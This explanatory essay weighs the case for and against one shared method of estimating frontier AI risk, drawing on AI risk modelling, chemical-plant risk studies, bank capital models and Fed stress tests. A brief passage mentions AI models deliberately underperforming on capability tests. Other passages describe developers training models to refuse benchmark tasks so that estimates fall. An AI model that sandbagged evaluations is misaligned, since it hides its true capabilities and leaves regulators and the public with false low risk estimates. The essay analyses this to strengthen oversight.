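# Correlated error and gaming under a single shared method for estimating frontier AI risk

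## How a frontier AI risk estimate is made and which parts could be common

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Around the time they release a model, they try to judge how much serious harm it could cause, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A *risk estimate* expresses that judgment as a number, either the probability or the expected amount of harm from an AI system over a given period.

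Each developer currently makes the judgment in its own way, often without arriving at a number. Some researchers would prefer a *shared method*, one prescribed procedure that every developer would use to turn evidence about its model into a risk estimate. Estimates from different companies would then be comparable, and a government could hold them all to one limit. However, a mistake in the procedure would affect every estimate, and a company that knows exactly how its estimate is calculated could lower it without reducing the danger. A risk estimate has several separable parts, and the severity of both problems depends on how much of the procedure developers share.

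### From a scenario to a number

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out a detailed six-step method that borrows heavily from nuclear safety and other high-risk industries. The researchers have so far tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Its core is a *risk model*, which is the chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a number attached to each step.

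The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which specifies an attacker, a target and a means of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations for cyber alone, using existing lists of each, so they kept the ones that have been common historically and dropped implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence networks. They also tried to cover the different ways AI might help attackers, including with new kinds of attack. They concede that their selection still favours familiar scenarios.

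Take an invented scenario: criminals break into mid-sized companies, lock their files and demand a ransom. The second step splits it into quantities that an expert could plausibly estimate, namely the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Suppose the attackers make 200 attempts a year between them. An attempt succeeds only if they get into the network (20%), run their software there unnoticed (25%), spread to the machines that matter (20%) and then carry out the extortion (50%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier stages went well, so they multiply:

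0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

If a successful attack does $20 million of damage, the expected harm is

200 × 0.005 × $20 million = $20 million a year.

How finely to divide the chain into stages is a judgment call. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match to a test, but they leave out routes that an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. The standard remedy is a "leak" term, an allowance for routes nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers their estimate.

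The third step is to establish the baseline, the $20 million of harm expected without AI. Modellers estimate it from incident records and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. To test such review, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but there was only one reviewer, and the team had warned them that some values might be false. For a figure the team had raised from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested 60%.

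AI comes in at the fourth step, when modellers choose *risk indicators*, which are measurable quantities used to set numbers in the risk model. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are one example. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that other researchers accept, whose tasks resemble the attack, and on which the best models fall well short of full marks. Trials that compare people working with and without the AI are more informative, but they are expensive and their results go out of date when the model does. Benchmarks also go out of date. The SaferAI team used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to develop its method in 2025, but by July 2026 models were scoring about 93% on it and it was useless for this purpose.

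In the fifth step, experts help convert a model's score into a probability of crime. For each of about five tasks of rising difficulty, they estimate how likely attackers are to get through a given stage of the crime with access to a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The modellers then draw a curve through the estimates. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence in the range. They answer alone, discuss, then answer again. One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, and few people know both AI and the field in question, so the team has also tried using language models in place of the experts. The language models' answers closely tracked those of one of two human groups.

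In the ransom example, suppose a new model scores well enough that the experts raise the chance of getting in from 20% to 40%, and of running unnoticed from 25% to 37.5%. The chance of success becomes

0.40 × 0.375 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%,

and expected harm rises to $60 million a year, of which AI accounts for $40 million.

The last step replaces these single numbers with ranges. Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, draw one value for every quantity, multiply the values together, and repeat this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In each run they take all the values from the same expert, so that an optimist's low guesses stay together. This produces a range of possible results, which supports statements such as "a 10% chance that expected damage exceeds $150 million a year". The range reflects how unsure the experts are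 about the quantities in the chain, but not whether the chain itself is right. Where a few rare events cause most of the damage, Murray and colleagues expect their method to give estimates that are too low.

### Judgments that move the answer tenfold

Because the estimate multiplies these quantities, errors in them multiply too. Suppose each of the four stages in the ransom example is really 1.8 times as likely as the experts think, so that the chance of getting in is 72% rather than 40%, the chance of spreading is 36% rather than 20%, and so on. None of these gaps would look like a wild disagreement among experts, but together they make the true figure about $630 million a year instead of $60 million.

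A real calculation shows where gaps this large arise. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the same general approach to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They estimated that giving the public access to a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm, and they openly acknowledged how uncertain that figure is.

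It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every later figure scales with that estimate, so the $67.9 billion would be $13.6 billion at the low end of the interval and $135.8 billion at the high end. A team that started instead from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 would get about a thirtieth of the $67.9 billion, though Anterola and colleagues think using that baseline would be a mistake.

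Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate of one kind of attack, the takeover of a company's whole network, in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage gave 0.084, while testing the model in a simulated network gave 0.60, because it completed the full attack in six of ten tries. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question and used 0.60. In the ransom example, a sevenfold gap would turn $60 million into $420 million. It matters much less in their own total, where using 0.084 would only lower the estimate from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing and other bulk crime.

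Safeguards change the estimate the most. If Anthropic let only vetted customers use the model, the estimate would drop from $67.9 billion to $0.32 billion, a factor of about 200. The multipliers behind that drop are the authors' own guesses, which they label "uncited author priors". The inputs that most affect whether a release looks acceptable are therefore also among those with the least evidence.

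### Which parts could be common

"One method" can mean anything from a standard form to a fully specified calculation. The table lists the layers of a method and illustrates them with the ransom example.

| Layer | What fixing it entails | In the ransom example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting format | Choosing the unit, the period, and whether to report total harm or only the harm AI adds | Dollars a year, with a 90% range |
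| Scenarios | Drawing up a list that every developer must model, and giving someone the job of revising it | Ransom attacks on mid-sized companies are on the list |
| Risk indicators | Naming the tests, the number of trials, the computing budget and the software around the model | Every model takes the same break-in test |
| Expert panel | Appointing one group, with one set of questions and one rule for pooling the answers | One panel decides that a given score means 1.5% |
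| Parameters | Prescribing values for quantities that do not depend on the developer | 200 attempts and $20 million for everyone |
| Way of combining | Settling the structure of the chain, which stages depend on each other, and how to run the simulation | Four stages, multiplied |
| Risk tolerance | Setting the level of estimated risk above which a developer must add safeguards or stop | $50 million a year |

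Some of these constrain developers much more than others. A common format leaves every substantive judgment with the developer. Common parameters remove judgments on which a developer has no special knowledge. If one company assumes that criminals make 200 attempts a year and another assumes 600, their estimates will differ threefold even if their models are identical. Indicators are harder to specify than they look. In tests of AI agents on the simulated network that Anterola and colleagues rely on, raising the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A rule that specifies the test but not the budget therefore leaves a lot of room for results to vary.

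Tolerance can be set separately from everything above it. A regulator could set one limit and let developers choose how to estimate risk, or prescribe the estimation method and let developers set the limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, favour defining the limit before anyone estimates the risk, partly to keep companies from justifying whatever level they have already reached. Even then, the result can depend on which harm the limit covers. With a tolerance of $50 million, the ransom example fails if the limit applies to total harm ($60 million) and passes if it applies to the harm AI adds ($40 million).

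### What is in force and what is on the table

European rules come closest to requiring risk models, but they prescribe none of the layers that determine the estimate. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign up must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which is too general to identify a particular method. Signatories may express the resulting estimate as a probability distribution or as a word like "moderate". They also define their own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and add a safety margin they consider appropriate. Two companies can therefore both comply and produce estimates that cannot be compared.

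The Code is also optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying EU AI Act, which the Commission was due to start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The drafters had no settled method to point to, so it would be unfair to blame them for the vagueness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. It found the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. It compared two leading designs, the scenario-based approach described above and one built on a Bayesian network, which maps how some events make others more likely. It also listed the use of several models among the open questions. International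 standards offer little help because most AI risk standards date from before frontier models and address narrow, single-purpose systems (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

Developers' own thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are set. In the company policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, which date from April 2025 to April 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to added expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten tries, and OpenAI classed it as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten tries, but no formal cyber threshold applied to it because Anthropic's policy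 did not have one.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones. For cyber, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete the whole simulated attack at a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they required the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run is still enough. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence does not yet support a number. For AI that speeds up AI research, their proposed limit is progress at five times the historical trend, sustained for at least three months. They estimated that Mythos Preview was at 2.66 times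 the trend.

No existing body could enforce such thresholds. SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for departing from its own framework, not for missing a common standard. Yet Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety framework, cited by Anterola and colleagues, that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### Errors and gaming

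Much of the dispute over a shared method is about how estimates can be wrong together and who benefits when they are. Suppose again that the true figure in the ransom example is $60 million a year.

Errors in two estimates are *independent* when knowing one error does not help you predict the other. For example, one developer might work from incomplete incident records and assume 120 attempts a year, while another counts some incidents twice and assumes 300. They report $36 million and $90 million. Both are wrong, but anyone who compares them can see that the difference needs explaining, and their average, $63 million, happens to be close to the true figure.

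A *common-mode error* is one mistake that moves all the estimates in the same direction. If the prescribed test gives models too little time, every developer's model might look no more useful than the tools criminals already had. Every developer would then put the chance of success at 0.5% and report $20 million. Averaging these identical figures would not reduce the error. Murray and colleagues warn of a similar problem within a single assessment. If testers fail to draw out what a model can do, because they tried too little or because the model deliberately underperformed, the failure becomes "a massive common cause of underestimation" across all the risk models that rely on those tests. A shared test procedure would spread the same failure across companies.

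*Gaming* means lowering the reported number without a matching fall in the real risk. A developer might train its model to refuse the particular tasks in the break-in test. The score drops and the estimate returns to $20 million, while criminals who word their requests differently still succeed 1.5% of the time. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could also delay a release to stay under their limit on the pace of progress. Their trend is about 16 points a year on an index of benchmarks, so a model that gains 24 points in 100 days is improving at 5.4 times the trend, which is over the limit. If the company holds the same model back for ten more days, the figure falls to 4.9, which is under it. They suggest outside audits as a remedy.

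*Method shopping* is a form of gaming in which a developer chooses whichever permitted method gives the most favourable number. For example, if the rules let developers count damage as either the ransom alone (say $5 million) or the ransom plus recovery costs ($20 million), a developer can choose the ransom alone and report $15 million a year without falsifying anything. Requiring everyone to use the same definition of damage removes that choice, but developers can still manipulate the test score as easily as before.

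## The case for one method: separate estimates are arbitrary

Supporters of a shared method worry about developers who are trying to be honest at least as much as they worry about deliberate method shopping. Suppose two competent teams study the same AI model, and one concludes that it will cause $10 million of ransom damage a year while the other concludes $60 million. A regulator learns very little about the model from that gap, because it reflects differences between the teams. If the two figures came from different models, nobody could tell which model was more dangerous. A tolerance of $50 million would stop whichever company had hired the more pessimistic analysts, so a company could try to stay under the limit by hiring optimistic ones.

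### Why the numbers have to be comparable

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for a single method. It followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Risk tiers are bands of expected harm, each with safeguards set in advance. A scheme might, for example, accept a 1% chance of serious harm but reject a 5% chance. That works only if a 1% estimate from one company means the same as a 1% estimate from another.

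Caputo and colleagues grant that the companies' divergent approaches have left room for experiment. But the public bears the risk from all the companies at once, and nobody can add up estimates that use different units, periods and starting points. A common measure would also help companies choose safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe a "risk budget", under which a company could use whichever safeguards brought its model under a set limit most cheaply, because it would measure the risk and the safeguards on the same scale.

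Anterola and colleagues are more concerned about competition. Suppose one company's tests lead it to delay a model for three months while it adds safeguards, and a rival with looser tests releases a similar model at once. Both can truthfully claim to have met their safety commitments. The careful company loses business because outsiders can't tell the commitments apart, so it comes under pressure to loosen its tests too. Anterola and colleagues call this "a race to the bottom in safety". A minimum threshold that every company measures the same way would limit how far the race could go. The argument rests on incentives rather than a documented case of a company loosening its tests, but the incentive is real enough, and the company with the most optimistic estimate will tend to release first.

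The commitments differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety policies in 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight, as Anterola and colleagues report. Even the leading companies treat the same hazard differently. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for added harm uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, while OpenAI's April 2025 capability thresholds specify no baseline. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a counterpart to OpenAI's top level, "Critical".

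The choice of baseline can matter more than anything about the model. OpenAI also accounts for other developers' behaviour through "marginal risk", roughly the risk that a model adds to what is already out there. In the ransom example, criminals did $20 million of damage a year before AI. Suppose rival models have since raised this to $50 million, and a new model would raise it to $60 million. That is $40 million more than in a world without AI, but only $10 million more than in the world as it stands. The second baseline also rises with every release, so under a limit of $15 million per model, one company after another could add $10 million and pass.

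### How far competent teams differ

None of this would matter so much if careful analysts generally reached similar numbers. Researchers in older fields have checked whether they do.

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams assessed the same ammonia store in an EU-funded exercise called ASSURANCE. They came from bodies such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Bologna, so inexperience is unlikely to explain their results. The plant had a refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to load and unload. All the teams had the same documents, a site visit and a chance to question the staff. Six of them calculated how often various accidents would happen. The seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

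Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared different teams' risk estimates in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Estimates for the rupture of one ten-inch pipe ranged from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500 years, a factor of 20,000. One team estimated that gas from a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people up to 570 metres away, while another put the distance at 3,800 metres.

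Gaps like these would have changed decisions. The Dutch criterion for new plants is based on the line where a permanent resident would have a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in an accident at the plant. Five teams produced comparable maps of that line, and its average distance from the plant ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. If each line were a circle, a house one kilometre away would have been too close according to three teams and far enough according to the other two.

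The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Nearly all of the six teams that calculated frequencies identified the same accidents as the most likely, and all six agreed on the least likely.

When banking regulators compared banks' internal models, they also found good agreement on order and poor agreement on level. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called *capital*, which absorbs the losses when borrowers do not repay. Riskier loans require more capital, which regulators express through *risk weights*. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as $50 million of risk-weighted assets. If the bank must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs $5 million for that loan.

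Most banks use risk weights that regulators set for each type of asset. The largest, about 100 worldwide by the estimate in Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, use an *internal model*, the bank's own method for estimating how risky its loans are. The model mainly estimates the probability that a borrower will default and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. The bank puts these estimates into a formula that regulators prescribe to get the risk weight. If the bank estimates that it would lose 20% of a loan after a default rather than 40%, it needs half as much capital for that loan. Banks therefore share a formula and a minimum standard, but supply many of the numbers themselves.

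The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions for their models' risk estimates, as of June 2012, for the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave figures only for borrowers it lent to, so these were estimates it used in practice. According to the committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier. They disagreed about how risky the borrowers were, and especially about how much a bank would lose after a default. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of that loss spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks applied one fixed loss figure to most of the list, and that figure varied from bank to bank.

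The Committee then calculated how a capital ratio of 10% would change if each bank replaced its own risk weights with the median ones. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would stay within one percentage point of 10%. For the outliers, it would move by as much as two points, so a bank reporting 10% might have 8% or 12% using the median weights.

This spread is much smaller than the one in the ammonia exercise. In a wider comparison of about 100 banks, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in risk weights to real differences in what the banks owned. It also noted that an outlier is not necessarily wrong, since nobody knows the true risk. Some outliers had explanations, but not all of these were reassuring. Several banks, for example, had applied estimates based on medium-sized firms to very large ones. The exercise could not show whether any bank had chosen its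 assumptions to save capital, though there is evidence from elsewhere that some did.

The borrowers on the common list rarely default, which gives banks little data. AI developers have far less data on catastrophes caused by AI, so there is no obvious reason to expect their estimates to agree more closely than the banks' do. The sevenfold gap between Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of the same success rate arose within a single team.

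If separate methods agree only on how models rank, a developer can probably still use its own method to tell whether its new model is riskier than its last one. But the absolute level of risk matters when anyone checks an estimate against a tolerance, or when a regulator compares it with another company's.

### What better analysts and feedback can do

One possible remedy is to insist on good analysts and let them choose their own methods. An experiment in finance gives some idea of how well that would work. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future and asked them the same six questions. One question was whether the market became more or less efficient between 2002 and 2018, which depends on how closely prices resemble a random walk. Each team chose its own measure of efficiency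 and estimated the average change per year.

The median answer was a fall of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the answers spanned 6.7 percentage points. One team reported a rise of 74,491% a year. Menkveld and colleagues call the spread across teams *nonstandard error*, in contrast to standard error, which measures the uncertainty from using a limited sample. Sampling alone would have produced a spread of about 3.4 points, half as much. The spread was smaller for questions that left teams less to decide, such as how clients' share of trading had changed.

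The teams had no reason to chase a striking result, because the organisers had promised co-authorship to everyone who finished. Their results differed because they made different but reasonable decisions. For example, some compared price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, and others compared days with months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find efficiency falling, while some that used longer ones found it rising.

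Stronger teams did not agree more closely. An increase of one standard deviation on the organisers' combined measure of team quality was associated with 2.8% more spread. *Nonstandard Errors II* (Menkveld 2022) breaks this result down. Having a senior academic on the team was associated with 19.4% less spread, but a stronger record of publication in top journals was associated with 26.4% more. The quality of the work predicted agreement better. Spread was a third lower among papers that reviewers rated one standard deviation higher, and a quarter lower where outsiders could more easily reproduce the results from the team's code.

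Feedback and revision reduced the spread of the estimates by 47.2% over the whole process, although no single stage had a statistically significant effect. After the first round, two anonymous reviewers commented on each paper, and the teams could revise their estimates. The teams then saw the five highest-rated papers, without the authors' names, and could revise again. Finally, they could submit any estimate they believed, including one that their own code had not produced.

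This result partly supports and partly weakens the case for a shared method. About half of the spread disappeared without a prescribed method, so developers could get some of the benefit by showing each other their work. But the other half remained among people who had read the best-rated papers and had nothing to gain by disagreeing, whereas AI developers have something to gain from a low number. The narrower spread also doesn't prove that the estimates became more accurate. Some teams may just have moved towards five papers that they knew the reviewers admired, and nonstandard error would fall to zero if every team used the same method, even a bad one.

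### Honest doubt and unexamined choices

An obvious objection is that the spread in estimates reflects real uncertainty. If experts do not know how much damage a model will do, their estimates ought to differ, and a rule that makes the estimates identical only hides that uncertainty.

This is right for some of the gaps in ASSURANCE. In one accident, a ship's tank breaks and refrigerated ammonia spills onto the water. Some of it dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams put the share that evaporates between 8% and 60%, because the science was unsettled. Their estimates of how far away the gas could kill ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Prescribing a share of 30% would have brought the teams' estimates closer together without adding to what anyone knew.

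Other gaps arose mostly because the teams answered different questions, rather than from ignorance. The teams also had to model a "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank. Some took this to mean that the tank vanishes and everything in it escapes at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof gives way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise. That is a bad sign for frontier AI, where, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

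If the spread between teams reflected honest uncertainty, each team would know about it and would report a range wide enough to include most of the other teams' answers. In an earlier European exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues cite, the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread of their best guesses. Menkveld and colleagues likewise found that most of their teams underestimated how far apart the answers would be.

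A *sensitivity analysis* helps separate real doubt from unexamined choices. The analyst changes one assumption at a time and records how much the estimate changes. The two teams whose estimates were $60 million and $10 million both assume 200 attempted attacks a year. The first team puts the chance of success at 1.5% and counts both the ransom and the cost of recovery, which total $20 million per successful attack. The second puts the chance at 1% and counts only the ransom, which is $5 million. If the first team adopts the second team's chance of success, its estimate falls from $60 million to $40 million. If it adopts the second team's definition of damage instead, its estimate falls to $15 million.

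Most of the gap therefore comes from the definition of damage, which a rule could settle without new knowledge about AI. The rest comes from uncertainty about how much the model helps criminals, which both teams should report as a range. The arithmetic shows which assumptions matter, but not why the teams differ on them. Someone still has to ask each team whether it had a reason for its choice and whether it would change its mind after seeing the alternative.

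The organisers of ASSURANCE did something similar after finding that the teams had assumed anything from 10 to 900 metres of the ten-inch pipe, in use for anything from 20 hours a year to all year round. They fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for four of the eleven accidents.

| Accident | Before | After |
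|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's connection to the unloading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

For the two pipes, nearly all of the disagreement came from details that the organisers could settle in a sentence. The truck connection was harder. One team had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It could find general failure statistics only for the first, so it had to guess the other three, and those guesses dominated its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, but trucks do sometimes move by accident, and a shared method that left out the three guessed causes could have led the teams to agree on a number that was too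 low.

Common inputs do not guarantee agreement. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the truck connection as the only accident for which the estimates still differed by much more than a factor of 100, but their figures show three others above that level. For the truck's tank, the gap grew about twentyfold because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold when it recalculated.

Changing one input at a time also requires models with comparable parts. The ASSURANCE teams' lists of contributing failures overlapped only partly, so the organisers could measure how much the teams disagreed about inputs but not about structure. Menkveld and colleagues used a broader technique, a *multiverse analysis*, which traces how the whole distribution of answers changes with each important analytical decision. It still requires knowing what those decisions are. This is a good reason for developers to share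 definitions, scenarios and a record of their assumptions, even if they still disagree about the values.

Even after the two teams agree on what counts as damage, their estimates are $60 million and $40 million, on either side of a $50 million limit. This uncertainty is real, but someone must still decide whether the model is within the limit. Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that increases with the uncertainty of the measurement and the severity of the possible harm. With a $15 million buffer, an estimate would have to be below $35 million, so the model would fail whichever team assessed it. If each company chose its own buffer, as the European Code allows, a company with the lower estimate could choose $5 million and pass. For some risks, Caputo and colleagues think the error bars are too wide for any number to be useful, and they would have companies work systematically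 through scenarios of harm instead.

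## The case against one method: a shared mistake and a fixed target

A critic can accept that separate estimates are partly arbitrary and still oppose a shared method. Teams that agree because they follow the same instructions may all be wrong, and a developer that has studied the instructions may find an easy way to get a low risk estimate. These two objections rest on different premises and call for different remedies, though people often conflate them.

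### How a shared method can hide a mistake

The objection about mistakes goes like this:

1. Every method of estimating risk contains mistakes that its designers do not know about.
2. Developers who use different methods make at least partly different mistakes, so their estimates of the same risk differ.
3. People notice the differences, look for the cause and sometimes find a mistake.
4. If the estimates agreed, people would take longer to find the mistake, because they have few other ways to check.

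If all four are true, a shared method will leave some mistakes in place for longer, and in every developer's estimate.

In the ransom example, a shared test that gave models too little time led every developer to report $20 million instead of $60 million, and each figure seemed to confirm the others. If one developer had used its own test and given a similar model a whole day, it would have reported $60 million. Anyone who asked why the figures differed would soon have found the time limit.

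This objection would apply even if everyone were honest, and even if a government ran all the tests itself and told the companies nothing about them.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Separate methods disagree for so many trivial reasons that one more disagreement may not attract attention. For example, a serious mistake could easily have gone unnoticed in the 20,000-fold gap between estimates for one pipe at the ammonia store. Developers also usually assess different AI models, so a gap between their estimates may reflect a real difference in risk. Disagreement is most informative when people apply two methods to the same model after agreeing on definitions.

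### How a fixed method rewards gaming

The objection about gaming has its own premises:

1. A developer gains from a lower estimate, for instance because it can release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards.
2. The developer knows how the method works, or can infer it from past results.
3. Some ways of lowering the estimate cost less than making the model safer.
4. The method stays the same for long enough to repay the effort.

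If these assumptions hold, estimates will gradually fall below the real risk. Suppose a developer spends $3 million working out what the break-in test contains and training its model to refuse those tasks, and passing the test saves it $1 million in safeguards on each release. The developer loses $1 million if the test changes after two releases, but gains $3 million if the test stays the same for six.

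Sharing a method increases the reward for gaming it. If ten developers use one method instead of ten different ones, a consultant can sell a trick for beating it to all ten rather than to just one.

Gaming can undermine even a method that starts out sound. The break-in test might be an excellent guide to risk until developers start training against it. But this objection fails if the easiest way to lower the risk estimate is to make the model safer. A test that draws on thousands of varied tasks comes closer to meeting that condition than one with forty fixed puzzles.

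Either objection can hold without the other. A secret test applied to honest companies can produce a shared mistake without any gaming. If a regulator instead approved a different method for each company and then kept those methods fixed, each company could learn to game its own, even though the methods had no mistake in common.

The obvious remedies for shared mistakes and gaming conflict. Publishing the method lets outsiders look for mistakes, but keeping it secret makes it harder for companies to game. Economists have worked out in theory when a regulator should keep its model secret, and American bank regulators have had to make that choice.

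### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

A bank *stress test* estimates whether a bank could withstand a hypothetical recession. Each year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, invents a severe recession, with features such as high unemployment and falling house prices. It estimates how much each large bank would lose and earn, and so how much capital it would have left. A bank might start with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets and end with 8%. The less capital the Fed expects a bank to have left, the more it requires the bank to hold in normal times.

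The first test, in 2009, covered 19 banks, and supervisors required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Supervisors were short of time, so they started from the banks' own estimates and adjusted them. In an April 2013 speech, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said that the Fed by then had more than 40 models of its own, with data on more than 350 million consumer loans.

The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests come close to a fully shared method. Its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019) committed the Fed to using the same models and assumptions for every bank, with no adjustments to the results for individual banks. The Fed's reasoning matches the case for a shared method in AI. Studies had found that banks' own models often estimated materially different losses for identical portfolios, so relying on them could give similar banks different results.

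Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, warned of a "model monoculture". If the Fed revealed more about its models, banks might stop maintaining their own and adopt the Fed's, which would make the test easier to pass. Since all models have blind spots, the banking system would then be vulnerable to "a single, common failure". He wanted to preserve the differences between the Fed's results and the banks' own because they were informative.

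Bernanke usually gets the credit for this warning, but the Fed later cited an earlier source for it, a *Wall Street Journal* article of 19 March 2013 by Til Schuermann, one of the early architects of the tests. The citation appears in a notice in the Federal Register (2019), published on 28 February 2019 alongside the policy statement, in which the Fed explained why it would not publish its models in full. Besides the risk of a monoculture, it gave two reasons:

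- Banks could change their business in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks.
- Banks might all buy whatever the models treated favourably, so that a shock to those assets would hurt them all at once.

As a compromise, the Fed decided to publish some of the important equations, loss rates for groups of similar loans, and the results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but not everything a bank would need to reproduce the test. Some commenters wanted full publication because they thought it would make the models more accurate. One opponent of full publication cited a study of the stress test once used by the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which found that full disclosure had made that test ineffective.

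### From secrecy to publication

The compromise lasted until December 2024. That month the Fed announced that it would revise the tests, and industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued it for more information and a say in the rules. On 24 October 2025 the Fed published its proposed models in detail and asked for comments on the models, the scenarios and the rules for designing scenarios. It later extended the deadline to 21 February 2026.

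The Fed's Board of Governors approved two final rules by six votes to one on 29 September 2026, according to its voting record (Federal Reserve, 2026), and announced them the next day. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will now invite comments on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The yearly comments on the models will cover significant changes, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, Wallstreetcn). Averaging will start in 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been open to public comment. The Fed expects the rules to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. It also opened a consultation on how it models banks' non-interest income.

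Banks and their supporters objected mainly to being judged by a model they could not examine. In remarks reported by ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. The groups that had sued welcomed the chance for anyone to review the models. After the final vote, trade groups argued that public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital more prudently.

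The shared-mistake objection can also be an argument for publishing the models, though its supporters don't always notice this. If one set of models determines every large bank's capital, a mistake in it affects them all, so it makes sense to let as many people as possible look for mistakes.

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, doubted that comments would work this way. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks would object to whatever raised their capital requirements and ignore whatever lowered them. Suppose a model contains ten mistakes, five that overstate losses by $1 billion each and five that understate them by the same amount, so the total is right. If banks point out only the overstatements and the Fed corrects them, the total becomes $5 billion too low, even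 though every correction was valid.

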